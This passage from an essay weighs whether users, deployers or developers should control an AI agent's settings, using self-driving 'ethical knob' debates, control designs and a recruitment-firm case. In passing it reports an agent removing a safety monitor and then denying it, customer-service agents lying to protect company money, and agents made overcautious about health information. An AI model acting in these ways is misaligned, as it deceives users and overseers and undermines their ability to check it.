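4. The user can judge the result and correct a bad choice.

When all four are true, imposing one setting on everybody gives many people a worse agent and protects nobody else.

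People differ on many tradeoffs. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see them so they could talk to friends and family who had seen them. A central rule can also fail the people it is meant to help. Members of minority groups have described platforms mistaking their posts about racism for hate speech.

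But people rarely want less of a quality if having more of it doesn't reduce another. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest an easy way to spot such cases before training: score a model's ordinary answers on two qualities and check whether the scores correlate. The correlation was 0.98 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.10 for helpfulness and complexity, which broadly matched the training results for each pair. But the check was misleading for the three objectives scored by GPT-4, which were also highly correlated, so a deployer can use it to decide which settings to investigate but not which to offer.

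Users bear most of the consequences when they choose the tone of a private conversation. They bear fewer when a colleague relies on a report that the agent wrote in a hurry, and almost none when the agent reveals somebody else's medical history. Users can also make choices they later regret. OpenAI's approach is for the model to point out what the user may have overlooked, for example before it sends an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will later think as the user's decision. This respects adults who take risks with their own affairs. OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18, who cannot remove them.

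Coarse settings are more likely to work as described than fine ones. Models in the economic games followed extreme priorities but barely distinguished a weight of a third from a half, so a choice between "brief" and "detailed" is more credible than one between 60 and 65. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may depart from its constitution. Deployers and users also cannot rely on asking the agent whether it followed a setting. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

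Users can judge tone as soon as they read a reply. They may not discover a missed source in a research report until months later, and they may never learn of a leak to an outsider. The deployer can make such results easier to judge by having the agent list what it checked and what it disclosed. OpenAI's new rules require its models to answer questions about their use of personal context fully and correctly, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), but a user who suspects nothing will not ask.

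What the deployer should do next depends on which premise is false. If users cannot judge the result, better reporting may be enough to justify leaving them in control. If the setting does not work, the deployer should fix or remove it. If the result affects somebody other than the user, giving the user better information does not solve the problem, because the person affected still has no say.

### The argument for deployer control

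A deployer often knows things about the context that neither the developer nor the user knows. A hospital knows which notes its staff may share with a patient's family, and a language school knows that its students learn more from blunt corrections. This knowledge gives them a reason to change the developer's defaults. The deployer of a general-purpose assistant has less of this knowledge, because it has little idea whether a user is planning a party or preparing a lawsuit.

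The deployer may also have to pay when the agent causes harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that is liable for an agent's mistakes has a good claim to control the settings that affect how likely those mistakes are.

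Liability makes the deployer consider other people's losses only to the extent that it expects to pay for them. Suppose exposing a customer record does £50 of harm on average, but customers discover and prove only one exposure in ten, so the company expects to pay £5 per record. If an hour of staff time is worth £30, the company gains from saving an hour as long as doing so exposes fewer than six records. If it counted the full harm, it should not expose even one, because the £50 of harm exceeds the £30 saved. Liability can also make an agent too cautious. A company that fears lawsuits may make its agent refuse to give useful health information, because the company would pay for a bad answer but not for the harm of a refusal.

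The remaining premise is that the deployer will use its control in users' interests. This is far from guaranteed, since some of the customer-service agents described earlier lied to protect their company's money without being told to. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not bind another company that builds a shopping assistant on the same model.

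OpenAI's requirement for an explicit instruction only partly protects users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that both users and deployers can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want this. OpenAI reasons that an explicit request keeps the change "transparent and legible". A user who asks for a one-sided essay knows that it is one-sided, but when the deployer makes the request in a hidden system prompt, the user reads the one-sided answer without knowing about the request.

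The case for deployer control is therefore strongest for changes that narrow the agent's job or protect people. If a bank limits its agent to questions about banking, customers notice and can ask elsewhere. But if the bank tells the agent not to mention a cheaper account, it earns more from customers who don't know the account exists. A developer could allow the first instruction and forbid the second, or at least require the bank to disclose it.

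### Self-driving cars and other people's risk

Philosophers and lawyers debated a similar problem with self-driving cars before AI agents were common. In a rare emergency, a car might have to choose between endangering its passengers and endangering people outside. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explored giving passengers a control that runs from full altruism through impartiality to full egoism.

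The control sets a weight on the passengers' lives relative to other people's, and the car multiplies it by the probability of harm. Suppose swerving has a 30% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. At equal weights, the car swerves. If the passenger's life counts twice as much, the weighted harm is 0.6 for swerving and 0.5 for staying on course, so the car stays on course. The choice changes at a weight of about 1.67.

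Contissa and colleagues argue that a knob would bring the moral and legal position closer to that of a human driver. The law may excuse a person who endangers another to save their own life in an emergency, but a manufacturer who programmes that choice in advance has no such excuse. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a driver reacts within a second, whereas the owner of a car with a knob could decide calmly at home to put every future pedestrian at greater risk.

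Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, defend a single mandatory setting that minimises harm to everyone in traffic. They argue that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone does worse when all of them do. These invented figures for a person's yearly risk of death, in deaths per million, show how it works:

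| | Other cars are impartial | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Your car protects you first | 3 | 6 |

Whatever other people choose, you cut your risk by 1 if your car protects you first. If everyone does this, everyone's risk is 6 instead of 4. People could therefore support a mandatory impartial setting out of self-interest, even though each would choose a selfish one if free to do so. A defender of the knob could suggest charging more to insure cars on a selfish setting. That would discourage some owners, but it would also let rich people buy safety by putting others at greater risk.

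A similar dilemma arises in an office where everyone has a scheduling assistant. Suppose revealing a colleague's private reasons saves the user an hour, but harms the colleague, who would give up three hours to prevent it. If every assistant does this once and every employee is the victim once, each person gains one hour and loses the equivalent of three. The staff would do better to agree on one privacy rule than to let each person choose their own.

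Gogoll and Müller's argument helps less when the people at risk never use the agent. A hospital patient has no assistant that can expose the administrators' records in return, so the administrators may all prefer a loose setting. They would then not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and appealing to their self-interest would fail. The case for protecting the patient would have to rest on the patient's own claim to privacy, which supports a constraint or a rule set by someone who represents patients as well as users.

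### Five designs for the control

Deciding who controls a setting leaves open what the control should look like. The main designs are vulnerable to different failures:

| Design | Incoherence | Manipulation | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free numeric weights | Likely, because users cannot see what the number trades | One changed number can affect every decision, but is easy to log | Good for the user's own affairs, poor for other people's |
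| Bounded ranges | Still likely, but with limited effects | Pressure moves to whoever sets the bounds | Better, if the people affected have a say in the bounds |
| Named presets with example outcomes | Less likely, because the deployer can test every preset | Names, order and examples can steer the choice | Good, because users can see what they are choosing |
| Written priorities | Likely, because words rarely give amounts | A small edit can have large effects | Open to any reader, but people can agree on the words and disagree on cases |
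| Weights inferred from behaviour | Likely, because the same behaviour can have many causes | Anyone who can influence the behaviour can influence the weight | Weak, because the user never chose the weight |

Bounds on a weight limit how bad the rate of exchange can get. On the scales of 10 hours and 100 records, a company could let users choose a privacy weight from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent could then expose up to 6.7 records to save an hour at 0.6, and up to 2.5 at 0.8. Option A exposes 7.5 extra records for each extra hour it saves, so the agent chooses option B at every setting in this range. This is good protection, but the company should tell users that the slider does not affect such choices. The range also does not limit the total number of records exposed. At 6.7 records an hour, an agent could expose 67 records to save 10 hours, so the company needs a separate cap on the total.

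Presets can offer compromises that no choice of weights would select. In the scheduling example, the list of free half-days never scores highest, whatever the weight on speed, but a designer can make it the middle of three presets: send the full diary, list the free half-days, or share nothing without asking. The deployer then has only three settings to test. It can still strongly influence which preset users choose through the examples it shows them. More people will accept sharing the full diary if the example shows a dentist's appointment than if it shows a disciplinary hearing. Each preset should therefore come with examples of a typical result and a bad one.

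Written priorities handle exceptions, such as the one for paramedics, better than a number does. They need examples to show their limits, and easy examples do not help much. OpenAI says it prefers examples close to a difficult boundary, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers. An instruction to respect colleagues' privacy is clearer with a difficult example, such as one where the agent may tell a client that a colleague is away but not that the colleague is at a job interview.

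Inferring weights saves users effort, but it can take control away from them without their noticing. When a feed learns from clicks, people sometimes try to steer it indirectly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes users who like other posts in the hope of seeing fewer of the kind they dislike. The system may treat those likes as real preferences, so an attempt to correct one weight can distort another.

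KIberblick describes several limits in OpenAI's October rules that reduce this risk. A model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. These rules protect the user's stated choices but do not help where there are none. In that case, an agent that has noticed a pattern could ask before changing a setting, for example whether the user always wants short summaries.

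### One agent with three settings

In a hypothetical case, a recruitment firm uses an agent to read candidates' files, check their work history and write to employers. The firm is the deployer, its recruiters are the users, and the candidates are third parties. The recruiters want to adjust the agent's tone, how long it spends on checks and how much it tells employers about candidates.

| Setting | Nobody may change | The firm decides | The recruiter decides |
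|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | No threats or false statements | House style for letters to employers | Everything else |
| Speed against thoroughness | No false claim to have made a check | The minimum check for each type of task | A preset at or above the minimum |
| Candidates' privacy | No deliberate disclosure of health details without consent, except in an emergency | What employers may see at each stage | Only whether to share less |

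Tone meets all four premises for user control when the recruiter is the only reader. Written instructions work well for tone because "be blunter" is easy to write and the recruiter can see the result at once. Inferring the recruiter's preferences is also acceptable, because a mistake leads to one awkward reply. A numeric weight would add little, because few people could say whether they wanted 6 or 7 out of 10 for warmth. The firm has a stronger claim to control the tone of letters to employers, because they go out in its name.

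The recruiter has to wait for the agent's answer, but letting the recruiter alone choose between speed and thoroughness could leave out the candidate's losses. For simplicity, suppose every file contains one error that would wrongly rule out a candidate. A quick check misses 5% of these errors, while a thorough check misses 1% but delays the recruiter by 50 minutes. If a missed error costs the firm £500, the thorough check saves the firm an average of £20 per file (4% of £500). At £30 an hour, the delay costs £25, so the firm gains by choosing the quick check. But if a missed error also costs the candidate £1,000, the thorough check saves £60 in total, which is much more than the cost of the delay.

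The firm should therefore require thorough checks before it rejects anyone and let recruiters choose in other cases. Presets suit this best, because recruiters learn more from "Quick: confirms the current job, about 10 minutes" and "Thorough: confirms every job and date, about an hour" than from a slider between speed and care. The firm can measure how long each preset takes and how many errors it misses, then update the descriptions. An agent that inferred the setting from behaviour might choose quick checks because recruiters rarely complain about them, but the candidates with most reason to complain never learn why they were rejected.

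A recruiter who sets the weight on candidates' privacy does not bear the result and usually cannot judge it, so the premises for user control do not hold. The recruiter may earn a commission if an employer hires the candidate, so letting recruiters set this weight freely would give the decision to someone with a reason to disclose too much. The firm has the same motive. Under European data protection law it is responsible for how it uses candidates' data, but it can expect to pay only for misuse that someone discovers.

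A fixed rule should cover health details. For less sensitive information, such as a candidate's current salary or reasons for leaving a job, the firm can write down what employers may see at each stage and let recruiters make the rule stricter. The firm should not let the agent learn a looser rule from recruiters who share freely. The agent also should not carry information from one context into another just because it is available. OpenAI's rules include the case of a user who once told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. A candidate who mentions a pregnancy while arranging an interview has at least as strong a claim to the same protection.

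The firm's rules would have more authority if a panel of past candidates helped write them and the firm published them where new candidates could read them. A recruiter who wants to tell an employer more than the rules allow can ask the candidate. The candidate's consent is a better reason to share the information than any setting the recruiter could choose.
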